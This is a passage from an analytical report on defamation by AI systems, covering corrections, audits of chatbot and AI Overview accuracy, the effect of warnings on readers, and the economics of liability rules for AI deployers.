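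Limiting damages in return for a correction is fair when the correction reaches roughly the same readers as the false statement. A newspaper can print a correction in its next issue, but a chatbot has no equivalent, and California's retraction statute probably does not cover a general-purpose chatbot anyway. A 1993 model law, which Texas and Washington have adopted in modified forms, is easier to adapt because it is not limited to the news media. It requires a correction that is likely to reach substantially the same audience. An AI company could argue that it meets this standard by contacting the users who received the accusation. Blocking the chatbot from naming the person would not meet it, because those users would not learn that the accusation was false.

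If courts applied such a law to AI output, companies would have a financial reason to build better correction systems. But a company should lose the law's benefit if its system repeats the accusation a month later. The statutes are written for a single publication and do not clearly cover repetition, although the claimant could argue that the new answer is a new libel.

### Whether people stop believing the claim

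In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Participants remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the correction supplied another cause, such as arson.

Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies of corrections and found that they reduced the influence of false information without quite eliminating it. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the error, and worse when they were delayed or people had seen the false information repeatedly. Findings about individual reputations are mixed. Emily Thorson (2016) found that a false claim could keep lowering people's opinion of a political candidate even after they accepted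 the correction. But Ullrich Ecker and Arnold Rodricks (2020) found that withdrawn allegations no longer affected participants' stated opinions of a person.

These studies used news reports and similar texts, so the size of the effect may differ for chatbots. They still suggest that the AI company should send the correction itself, quickly, and explain the mistake where it can. For example, "We confused him with another man" gives the reader an explanation to replace the false story. An error message in place of a name explains nothing, and someone who has already read the accusation might think there is something to hide.

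### What an adequate correction would contain

The company would first have to stop the accusation from appearing again, in any likely wording, in every product whose output it controls. A developer should also alert business customers who use the same model. True statements about the person and answers about other people with the same name should remain available.

The company would then have to test the repair with many differently worded questions. Suppose the model still makes the accusation in 1 per cent of its answers. A tester who asks 20 times has about an 82 per cent chance of missing it. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, the tester needs about 300 answers, all without the accusation, to questions that resemble what users ask. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the filter or the search system.

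The complainant also needs a record of the original answer, the date of the complaint, the repair and the test results. In his essay, reprinted by the Berkman Klein Center, Zittrain called for an independent record of how companies deliberately shape their models' answers, and pointed to the centre's Lumen database, which collects legal demands that led Google to change its search results. Lumen does not yet cover privacy demands because they raise complications. A public entry about Holmen would repeat the murder accusation, so the full record might have to go only to him and the regulator.

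The last part is notifying the people who saw the claim. The GDPR already requires organisations to tell recipients about a rectification or erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and a heading in Holmen's complaint requests such notice. A chatbot provider could search its stored conversations for the accusation and attach a correction to each one that contains it. It could not reach people who had deleted their conversations or used the service without an account, and the search would raise privacy concerns. People often read AI Overviews without signing in, so the company could show a temporary correction to anyone who makes the same search, much as Google's later overviews about Verlagshaus24 did.

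## How often deployed systems are wrong, and what readers do with warnings

Researchers who check every answer an AI system gives to a set of questions can also count the errors that nobody would have complained about.

### News answers from AI assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of this kind. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant wrote them. They checked accuracy, sources, context, added commentary and whether the answer separated fact from opinion. They classed an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

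The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common problem, in 31 per cent of answers, was poor sourcing, a category that includes true statements with a missing or irrelevant link. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20 per cent.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant quotation problem (only answers with quotations) |
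|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% |

Gemini's poor result came mainly from its sourcing. On accuracy the four assistants were close together, at between 18 and 22 per cent.

Of these results, the quotation errors come closest to defamation, because a false quotation attributes words to a real person. Perplexity rewrote a trade union leader's remarks about pay cuts in Birmingham and apparently made up a statement by the city council. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's conviction was quashed, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was under way. The BBC journalist who rated this answer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police".

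The questions came from real searches, and the organisers did not try to trick the assistants. However, they asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's articles where possible, which few users would do. The raters also worked for news organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their content. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between them, but it could not stop a journalist from marking all four strictly. Nobody rated human-written news summaries by the same standard, so there is no baseline.

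The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024. Among the answers it assessed, the share with significant problems fell from 51 per cent of 362 in that test to 37 per cent of 237 in the EBU study. The EBU does not seem to have repeated the study in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results in July.

### Newer chatbots and misleading questions

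Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. They turned each day's BBC reports into multiple-choice questions, 2,100 in total across six languages. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 per cent correctly, Grok 4 95.0 per cent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4 per cent and GPT-5 85.0 per cent. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, answered 69.0 per cent correctly.

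The test offered five options to choose from, which real users do not get. When the researchers repeated it for one day with free answers, scores fell by an average of 16 to 17 per cent. BBC articles are also easy for search software to find, so questions about less prominent sources would probably produce more errors.

The researchers then changed details in some questions so that they assumed something untrue. Models that had answered at least 88 per cent of the ordinary questions correctly answered only 19 to 70 per cent of the altered ones correctly, and the most easily misled model accepted the invented fact 64 per cent of the time. This matters for reputation because people also ask leading questions about each other, as in Goldberg's example of the professor. But the altered questions were about news events, so the 64 per cent figure does not measure how often a chatbot would invent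 a crime.

A test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had a more encouraging result. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. They did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test used 30 questions, six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Every chatbot caught the error in a question about why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

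The two findings are compatible. Journalists had usually exposed the propaganda already, so a chatbot that searched the web could find the rebuttal. But when a model has just invented an accusation about a plumber, a search can't find a rebuttal because nobody has published one.

Answers also vary from day to day. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many reliable answers, but also outdated ones and a few that contradicted the same model's earlier answers.

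### The 91 per cent figure for AI Overviews

The EBU left out Google's AI Overviews because they often did not appear for the EBU's news questions. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, produced the best-known measurement of their accuracy at the request of The New York Times. The newspaper's article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that the overviews were accurate in 85 per cent of 4,326 searches in October 2025. In February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3, the figure was 91 per cent.

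Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Software ran each search and saved the overview and the passages it cited. Oumi then used one AI model to judge whether the overview contained the right answer, and another to check every sentence against the cited passages. Its staff checked only small samples by hand.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3 per cent of their original results on a corrected version that Google compiled. This reply addresses the wrong answers but not the choice of questions. People often search for things that are easier to answer than SimpleQA's questions, so the error rate on ordinary searches could be lower than 9 per cent.

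As the answers became more accurate, the cited pages fully supported the correct ones less often. In October, 37 per cent of the correct answers were not fully supported, and by February the figure was 56 per cent. Only 39 per cent of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported. An unsupported claim may still be true, and Oumi acknowledges that Google may have used text it did not cite.

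These results complicate the Munich court's suggestion that Google could check an overview against its sources. About a third of the claims in the overviews lacked support, so a filter that deleted all unsupported claims would also remove many true ones. Google could avoid most of that loss by applying the filter only to accusations against people and businesses.

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, puts the number of false summaries at up to 225 billion a year, or more than 600 million a day. That figure follows if half of all searches show an overview and 9 per cent of those overviews are wrong. If only a fifth of searches showed one, the total would be 90 billion a year. Both totals assume that overviews are wrong as often on simple queries, such as opening hours,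 as on difficult quiz questions. *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, published by The Decoder, notes that Oumi's study did not test ordinary search results, so it cannot show whether people were better informed without the overviews.

### Why an error rate is not a defamation rate

None of these audits counted false statements that would damage a real person's reputation. Most of the errors they counted would not support a lawsuit. One AI Overview gave the wrong year for the opening of the Bob Marley Museum. Another reported no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma in the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to a page that listed him. The second error concerns a named person, but few people would think less of Ma because of it.

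The audits could also miss defamatory statements. Oumi judged only whether an overview answered the question correctly, not whether its other claims were true. If someone searched for a dentist's date of birth and the overview gave the right date but added an invented fraud conviction, Oumi would have counted it as accurate.

Benchmarks also tend to ask about well-known people and events, because researchers need answers they can verify. Work by Kalai and colleagues suggests that models are more likely to invent facts about private individuals, so a good score on questions about famous musicians is weak evidence that a model will be accurate about a local plumber.

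OpenAI has a more relevant test, PersonQA, which asks factual questions about people and is designed to provoke hallucinations. In its April 2025 report on the models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gave hallucination rates of 33 and 48 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the earlier o1. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, so it got more right as well as more wrong. But PersonQA does not distinguish a wrong birthplace from a false criminal record, and those models are now old.

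Estimating defamation from Chandler's total would require knowing what share of the false answers damage an identifiable person. Google would produce 225,000 such statements a year if the share were one in a million, and 225 if it were one in a billion.

Researchers could measure how often AI systems falsely accuse people by recruiting private individuals whose records they can check, asking the systems neutral and leading questions about them, and counting the false accusations. They would need a very large sample, because if one answer in 10,000 contained a false accusation, a test the size of Oumi's would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding none.

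### Whether warnings change what people believe

The Miami Herald's reprint quotes the small print under AI Overviews as "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses." The Decoder's report on the same study quotes it as "AI responses may include mistakes", without the advice to double-check. The difference supports Judge Adams's refusal in *Starbuck v. Google* to assume what Google's warnings said.

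Experiments suggest that warnings have some effect. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

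Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson (2025) gave 400 people logic and estimation tasks and tested three ways to stop them from relying on a model's wrong answers, including a written disclaimer. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally did not help people tell when to trust the model.

A label can also make people doubt things that are true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled AI-generated, whether or not the headlines were true. Labelling a headline "false" lowered its rating about three times as much.

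Google puts the same warning under every overview, so it resembles Altay and Gilardi's general label more than Kim's expressions of doubt. Readers cannot use it to tell a correct answer from an invented criminal conviction. None of the three experiments tested a false accusation against a real person, so they cannot show how many readers would believe one with a warning beneath it.

People may not notice warnings. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) reports that an average of 24 per cent of respondents across nine countries remembered seeing a label on AI-made content in the previous week, though some of the rest may not have come across any labelled content.

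Surveys of trust give very different results depending on the question. In the 2026 Digital News Report, 20 per cent of people worldwide and only 6 per cent in Britain said they trusted answers from AI chatbots, according to Press Gazette. The EBU report cites separate BBC research in which just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey in six countries, found that half of the people who see AI search answers trust them. In a libel claim, the company could cite the 6 per cent figure and the claimant the 50 per cent figure, but neither shows whether anyone believed the answer in dispute.

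### How often people open the sources

In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, a third of those who saw AI search answers said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28 per cent said they rarely or never did.

The 2026 Digital News Report found that 42 per cent of people who use chatbots for news always or often click through, according to Press Gazette. iMEdD Lab, a Greek journalism organisation, gives the report's figure as 4 per cent across 27 markets, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. The lower figure probably includes people who never use chatbots for news. Advanced Television puts the share who do at 10 per cent, and 42 per cent of 10 per cent is about 4 per cent.

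*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes British research in which 26 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would click on a link to a media site, compared with 34 per cent of Google users who saw an AI Overview. An overview reduced people's willingness to click by 18 per cent.

Browsing records show much less clicking than people report. The Pew Research Center analysed the Google searches of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a link inside the AI summary in only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one, and on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of pages with a summary and 16 per cent of pages without one. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others,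 so the summaries may not have caused all of these differences. But the 1 per cent figure does not depend on that comparison, and it is hard to reconcile with a third of people consistently checking the sources.

In February 2026, 56 per cent of correct answers lacked full support from the sources they linked to, so even a reader who opened every link might be unable to confirm a true statement, let alone spot a false one.

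### Whom readers blame

In a BBC survey cited by the EBU, 42 per cent of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. They held both the AI provider and the news brand responsible, which suggests that many readers would blame a news outlet for a false AI summary such as Apple's. People were predicting their own reactions, so the real loss of trust could be smaller.

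News brands also make AI answers more convincing. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey in which trust in an AI answer depended on the news outlets it cited. If so, a false citation harms both the person accused and the outlet cited. For example, ChatGPT's accusation against Jonathan Turley was more believable because it falsely cited The Washington Post.

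Readers who blame the outlet for an error in an AI summary put pressure on an organisation that cannot correct it, while the company that can correct it escapes part of the blame. This is a reason not to leave liability to public opinion.

### What this means for the courts' assumptions

The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* relied partly on warnings in deciding that a reader would not take ChatGPT's answer as fact. The Munich court assumed that people would take an AI Overview at face value because it made sense on its own.

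For AI Overviews, the evidence supports the Munich court. People often see these answers without asking for them, very rarely open the links, and see the same small warning whether the answer is correct or incorrect. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google still says people can "dig deeper and verify". They can, but Pew's figures suggest that very few do. Clicks do not measure belief, though, and some people who ignore the links may also ignore the overview.

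The evidence on private chatbots is more mixed. Users have chosen the tool, many say they distrust it, and warnings somewhat reduced reliance in the experiments. Disbelief is therefore plausible for someone like Fred Riehl, who had the real court document. But participants still accepted some wrong answers despite the warnings, so the evidence does not justify a general rule that a warned user will disbelieve a chatbot.

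These surveys and experiments did not cover customer-service bots or bots that post in public. The Hamm judges found no evidence that customers generally distrust a business's chatbot. Britain's 6 per cent figure does not provide that evidence, because a patient may trust a clinic's bot about its own doctors more than a general chatbot about the news. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that a newspaper article with an AI label would still do most of the damage to a person's reputation that it would do without one.

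Courts also ask what a reasonable reader would understand, which is not the same as what most readers do. A judge could accept that almost nobody clicks the links and still think a reasonable employer would check before rejecting a job applicant. But if the judge expects that check, the company should have to show that its links would have revealed the error.

### How quickly the figures go out of date

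The BBC's comparison covered only about six months, and Oumi's improvement from 85 to 91 per cent took four months. By the time the EBU published its report in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced the default model behind the ChatGPT answers the journalists had rated.

A court therefore needs figures for the system that produced the disputed statement. Keene first complained about an AI Overview in May 2025, before either of Oumi's tests. The Munich publishers ran their searches in January 2026, between the two tests. Google could not use the February score to show how reliable its system was on either occasion, and the October score would not help a claimant today prove that the system is still unreliable. Google's own test results from the relevant week would be better evidence, but claimants can usually get those only through discovery.

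Evidence about readers also goes out of date as their habits change. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) notes that weekly use of generative AI in six countries rose from 18 to 34 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Pew collected its browsing data in the middle of that period, when many people were still new to AI summaries. Readers may since have learned to distrust the summaries, or may have stopped checking them after a long run of correct answers.

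## Does liability make deployers oversee outputs better?

Deployers would pay to check more answers for errors, but much of the benefit would go to other people, such as a plumber whom a chatbot would otherwise have wrongly called a thief. The economic argument for liability is that a company takes more care when it also has to pay for the harm its errors cause.

### The economics of care

The American judge Learned Hand put this argument into a formula in 1947. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). An owner was negligent if they skipped a precaution when B was less than P × L.

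Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) applied similar reasoning to the legal system as a whole. Calabresi argued that the system should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. This often means placing liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply.

Steven Shavell, a Harvard economist, worked out how different liability rules affect behaviour. Suppose a company spends x on care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. If an accident does harm h, the expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the company pays h after every accident, so its own expected cost is the same, and it will choose the x that minimises it. Under negligence the company pays only if it spent less than courts require. If courts require that same x, the company will spend exactly that much, because spending more would bring it no further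 benefit.

Negligence and strict liability differ in how they affect the amount of a risky activity people do. Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle* gives the example of cyclists, who may be negligent if they ride without a helmet but not because they ride often. Similarly, a search company that checked its AI summaries properly would pay nothing under negligence for the remaining errors, so it would have no reason to show fewer summaries. Under strict liability it would pay for those errors too, and might drop summaries from searches where they add little.

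Shavell (1980) assumed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that the legal system costs nothing to run. In practice, victims have to discover the statement, pay a lawyer and prove their case, so many never collect anything. The company's expected payments are then much smaller than the harm it does.

Calabresi's principle also points to different companies for different AI errors. A developer can most cheaply reduce a model's tendency to invent facts, a retailer can most cheaply stop its bot from discussing criminal records, and a newsroom can most cheaply check its own quotations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if several parties can reduce the harm, any party without liability will invest too little in prevention. It also states that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated this liability. Colorado, however, has done so only for discrimination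 claims over important decisions that software influenced. A 2026 law there divides fault between developers and deployers according to each one's share, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes.

### What each rule rewards

| Rule | When the deployer pays | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Whenever a false statement does harm | Any check that costs less than the damages it avoids, and showing fewer low-value answers | Harm that victims never discover or cannot prove |
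| Negligence | When it skipped a reasonable precaution | Testing and safeguards that it can document | Errors that remain despite reasonable care |
| Liability only after notice | When it repeats a statement after a complaint | Fast and lasting handling of complaints | The first victim, and anyone who never learns of the statement |

American defamation law combines negligence with notice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a 1983 libel case about a phone book that printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". The misprint was presumably unintentional, but someone could have caught it by proofreading.

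A negligence rule can reward paperwork as well as care. A company may spend money on policies and benchmark reports that will impress a judge while neglecting a dull check that would prevent more errors. Courts can limit this by asking whether the company ran a particular check, such as comparing an accusation with its sources.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how the incentive can fail. Suppose one answer in 100,000 contains a false accusation that does $20,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $0.20 an answer. If 1 per cent of victims sue successfully and win $50,000 each, the company's expected liability is only $0.005 an answer.

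An automatic check costs $0.01 per answer and removes 80 per cent of the false accusations. It saves society $0.16 of harm, sixteen times its cost, so a company that skips it is negligent under Hand's formula. But it saves the company only $0.004, so a company that cared only about money would skip the check and pay the occasional judgment.

| Victims who win | Expected liability per answer | Amount the check saves the company | Does the $0.01 check pay? |
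|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.005 | $0.004 | No |
| 2.5% | $0.0125 | $0.01 | Breaks even |
| 5% | $0.025 | $0.02 | Yes |
| 10% | $0.05 | $0.04 | Yes |

Checking saves the company money only if more than 2.5 per cent of victims win. Checking 100,000 answers costs $1,000 and catches the one false accusation among them four times out of five, so preventing one costs $1,250 on average. If 2.5 per cent of victims win $50,000 each, the company also loses an average of $1,250 per accusation.

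These calculations assume strict liability. If courts used a negligence rule and accepted the check as reasonable care, running it would remove all of the company's liability instead of 80 per cent. The threshold would fall to 2 per cent. However, victims would also have to prove negligence, so probably fewer would win.

A complaint makes the error much easier to find, because the company no longer has to search 100,000 answers. If investigating would cost $200, and the complainant would have a one-in-five chance of winning $50,000 over a repetition of the error, ignoring the complaint would save $200 but add $10,000 of expected liability. A notice rule can therefore work well for complaints even if it gives the company no reason to check answers beforehand.

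Higher damages could make up for the victims who never sue. With 1 per cent of victims winning, each award would have to be $2 million for the company's expected payments to equal the harm. American courts rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation, which would limit the award to about $200,000. Even that would make the check worth its cost, since it would then save the company $0.016 an answer. But in cases about matters of public concern, the claimant has to prove actual malice to get punitive damages, which is very difficult for a first false answer.

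Cheaper checks may be more realistic. Suppose a simple filter costs $0.001 an answer and reliably picks out the one answer in 100 that accuses a named person or business. If the company runs the full check only on those answers, the average cost falls to $0.0011 and the check still saves $0.004. The company then gains from checking even when only 1 per cent of victims win. A court or regulator could therefore do more by requiring a targeted check than by requiring companies to check every answer.

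### Refusing to answer

A company can also avoid liability by refusing to discuss named people. Suppose the example's figures describe answers about them, and each answer is worth a combined $0.30 to the user and the company before counting any harm or the cost of checking. The table assumes that 10 per cent of victims win.

| Choice | Net value to society | Result for a company that earns $0.002 an answer | Result for a company that earns $0.03 an answer |
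|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without checking | $0.10 | –$0.048 | –$0.02 |
| Answer after checking | $0.25 | –$0.018 | $0.01 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Checking answers is best for society, but the company with the smaller profit will refuse to answer. It would refuse even if only 1 per cent of victims won, because its expected liability of $0.005 would still be more than its profit. Raising damages makes this problem worse unless checking becomes cheaper or the answers become more profitable.

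Some refusals do little harm. An appliance retailer's customers lose almost nothing if its bot will not discuss a repairer's criminal record. If a search company leaves out the AI summary, people can still find the information through the ordinary links. Blocking a name throughout a chatbot, as OpenAI did with Brian Hood's, does more harm because it also stops the chatbot from giving accurate information about the person.

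### What Google did about Gemma

In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, publicised an answer from Gemma, a family of Google models that anyone can download. When asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma generated a claim that a state trooper had accused her, during a 1987 campaign, of pressuring him to obtain prescription drugs and of "non-consensual acts". The campaign was actually in 1998, the trooper did not exist, and the links in the answer led to error pages or unrelated articles.

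Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive and called the answer an act of defamation. Google then withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Google said it had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions, and that it had never intended this use. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API.

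Blackburn had not sued, and as a public figure she would have struggled to prove actual malice over a first false answer. But Robby Starbuck's lawsuit, filed in October, already covered Gemma, so Google faced legal risk, political pressure and bad publicity. Nobody outside the company can say how much each mattered. The timing suggests that politics and publicity mattered more, since Google did not withdraw the model after Starbuck's letters that summer but did after Blackburn's letter.

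The withdrawal was also narrow. In November Blackburn objected that developers had already put copies of Gemma into hundreds of other products (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). Google cannot recall those copies, so the companies that use them would have to add their own filters. She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and concluded that Google already knew how to prevent the problem. One correct answer is weak evidence of that, and a safeguard that works in a large commercial model may not work in a small one that people run on their own computers. A claimant could still start from the comparison to argue that a safer design was available.

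Google put Gemma back in AI Studio after about five months. It released the new generation, Gemma 4, on 2 April (The Next Web, 2026). Google's announcement, *Gemma 4*, covers reasoning, coding and infrastructure security but not false statements about people. The new models may well be more accurate, but the public cannot tell from the announcement whether Google fixed the problem Blackburn complained about.

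### Responses to other claims and rulings

The Munich ruling is a better test of liability, because a court ordered Google to stop. Google is not known to have made any general change to AI Overviews as a result, and its overviews about Verlagshaus24 had changed before the judgment.

Three months after the ruling, Google refused to act on the Aachen doctor's complaint about AI Mode. According to Pfitzer, new searches still produced similar texts after the doctor's lawyer sent a warning. This is one complaint about a related product, so it doesn't show how Google handled other cases, but it suggests that the Munich order had not led to reliable complaint handling. Pfitzer, whose firm advises businesses, recommends that companies offering AI answers set up a working process for checking and deleting false statements about people. Smaller companies may take that advice more seriously than Google,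 for which a fine of €250,000 is trivial.

Legal pressure had a clearer effect on Aesthetify, the German beauty-treatment company that changed its chatbot after a complaint, and on OpenAI, which agreed to filter its answers about Hood. Both corrected the particular statement a claimant had identified, which is what a notice rule rewards.

Other companies made larger changes while facing little risk of paying damages. After public criticism, Apple suspended its summaries for all news apps and CNET reviewed all its AI-drafted articles. Publicity can threaten the reputation of a whole product, whereas a lawsuit usually concerns a few sentences. Meta's settlement with Starbuck is an intermediate case, because he became an adviser to the company he had sued.

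None of these cases shows what the company would have done without the complaint. Researchers could get better evidence from the Munich ruling by asking AI Overviews the same questions about businesses in Germany and Austria, before and after an appeal decision. If false accusations fell only in Germany, liability would be a likely cause. But Google may use the same system in both countries, and then the comparison would not show whether liability had an effect.

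### Notice and takedown

Liability after notice has a longer record in copyright law. Under a 1998 American statute, online services are protected from liability if they promptly remove material when a copyright owner complains. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield (2016) studied a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them about Google search results. About 4 per cent of the requests targeted material that clearly did not match the copyrighted work, and 28 per cent raised serious questions about their validity.

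These figures measure bad requests, not wrongful removals. Sjoera Nas of the Dutch group Bits of Freedom tested removals in 2004. She put a text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli on websites hosted by ten internet providers, then complained to the providers in the name of an invented copyright society. Seven removed the text, although its copyright had long expired.

The same could happen with AI answers. A convicted fraudster could tell a chatbot company that a true statement about the conviction is false, and the company would lose very little by deleting it. When a website removes a user's post, the user may notice and object. Generated text has no author who could object, so excessive removal is harder to detect. A company could reduce the problem by asking for evidence and checking court records, but this would slow down genuine complaints.

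### The chilling effect of libel law

Libel law can also discourage people from publishing true statements, especially when truth is expensive to prove. Eric Barendt and colleagues (1997) interviewed editors, publishers and lawyers in Britain and found that they removed material for fear of being sued. Chris Dent and Andrew Kenyon (2004) compared newspapers in Australia, where claimants did not have to prove fault, with newspapers in the United States. The American articles contained defamatory allegations at nearly three times the Australian rate. The comparison cannot show how many of the allegations missing from Australian newspapers were true, and the two countries' newspapers differ in other ways.

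An AI company has less reason than a newspaper to defend a true accusation. A newspaper that exposes a corrupt mayor gains readers and prestige, but a chatbot provider earns very little from repeating the story to one user.

Liability may affect readers too. Daniel Hemel and Ariel Porat (2019) argued that strict defamation law makes speech more believable, because people know that a liar may have to pay. But Yonathan Arbel and Murat Mungan (2019) concluded that if readers trust statements more, the remaining false ones do more damage. This could matter a great deal for AI answers, since people already rarely open the sources. A legal rule that halved the number of false accusations would do less good if readers also came to believe that checking was unnecessary.

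### Malpractice and the quality of medicine

American states have changed their medical malpractice rules at different times, so researchers can compare patient outcomes. Between 2003 and 2005, five states capped damages for pain and suffering. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared hospitals in those states with hospitals in 26 states without caps. Avoidable injuries rose by 10 to 15 per cent, according to a Jotwell review of their working paper. The published version, *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), also links caps to more preventable injuries, as the theory predicts. The researchers accepted that some other change in those states could be responsible.

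Most other studies have not found the effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Outside obstetrics, 15 of 20 studies of patient deaths found no association with the risk of being sued, and none of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found one. Crude measures can hide a real effect, but the review gives little support to the idea that more liability reliably improves care.

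Liability can also make doctors avoid risky procedures for fear of a lawsuit. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, call this "negative" defensive medicine and distinguish it from ordering unnecessary tests. A chatbot that refuses to discuss named people is a close parallel. They reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on damages reduced the number of some services without clearly harming patients. Their work received funding from a hospital association, which has an interest in that conclusion.

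Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality?*, found evidence that care improved in states that began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards, but found no decline in quality after states capped damages. Courtemanche and Garuccio add that the improvement appeared in areas where care had been poor. If AI companies respond in the same way, a court may improve oversight more by specifying a check than by awarding a large sum without explaining what the company should have done.

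Weak enforcement may explain many of the disappointing results. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) estimated that New York had 7.6 negligent injuries for every malpractice claim. Most of the claims sampled did not involve a negligent injury, so the chance that a negligent injury led to a claim was lower than one in 7.6. According to the Jotwell review, about 2 per cent of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six valid claims brings no payment. If those rates applied to accusations made by AI systems, about 1.7 per cent of victims would receive money, below the 2.5 per cent threshold in the worked example.

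AI companies differ from doctors in ways that could make liability more effective. Insurance pays most malpractice claims, and a doctor's premium usually doesn't depend on their own record, whereas a large AI company can pay its own judgments. One change to a company's software can also prevent the same error in millions of answers. But an injured patient knows about the injury, while someone whom a chatbot defames in a private conversation may never find out.

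### Objections to relying on lawsuits

Lawsuits favour people with money or an audience. A victim who has lost $20,000 will not sue if the lawyers cost $60,000 and victory is uncertain. Starbuck is a well-known activist and Blackburn is a senator, so companies may learn to protect prominent people and ignore everyone else. Other people benefit from such cases if the company adds a general check on accusations, but not if it only filters the claimant's name. Germany partly avoids the problem by granting quick injunctions and letting consumer associations sue over misleading commercial statements. Courts elsewhere could order losing companies to pay the claimant's legal costs.

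A company may find it cheaper to add a disclaimer than to check its system's statements. In the earlier example, if 3 per cent of victims would win, the $0.01 check is worth running because it saves the company $0.012. If the company then adds a free warning that persuades judges to reject two-thirds of the claims that would have won, its expected liability falls from $0.015 to $0.005. The check now saves only $0.004, less than it costs, so the company drops it. Readers may be slightly more careful, but the accusations continue. Courts can prevent this by treating a warning as one piece of evidence about what a reader understood, and by still asking whether the company could have checked the statement.

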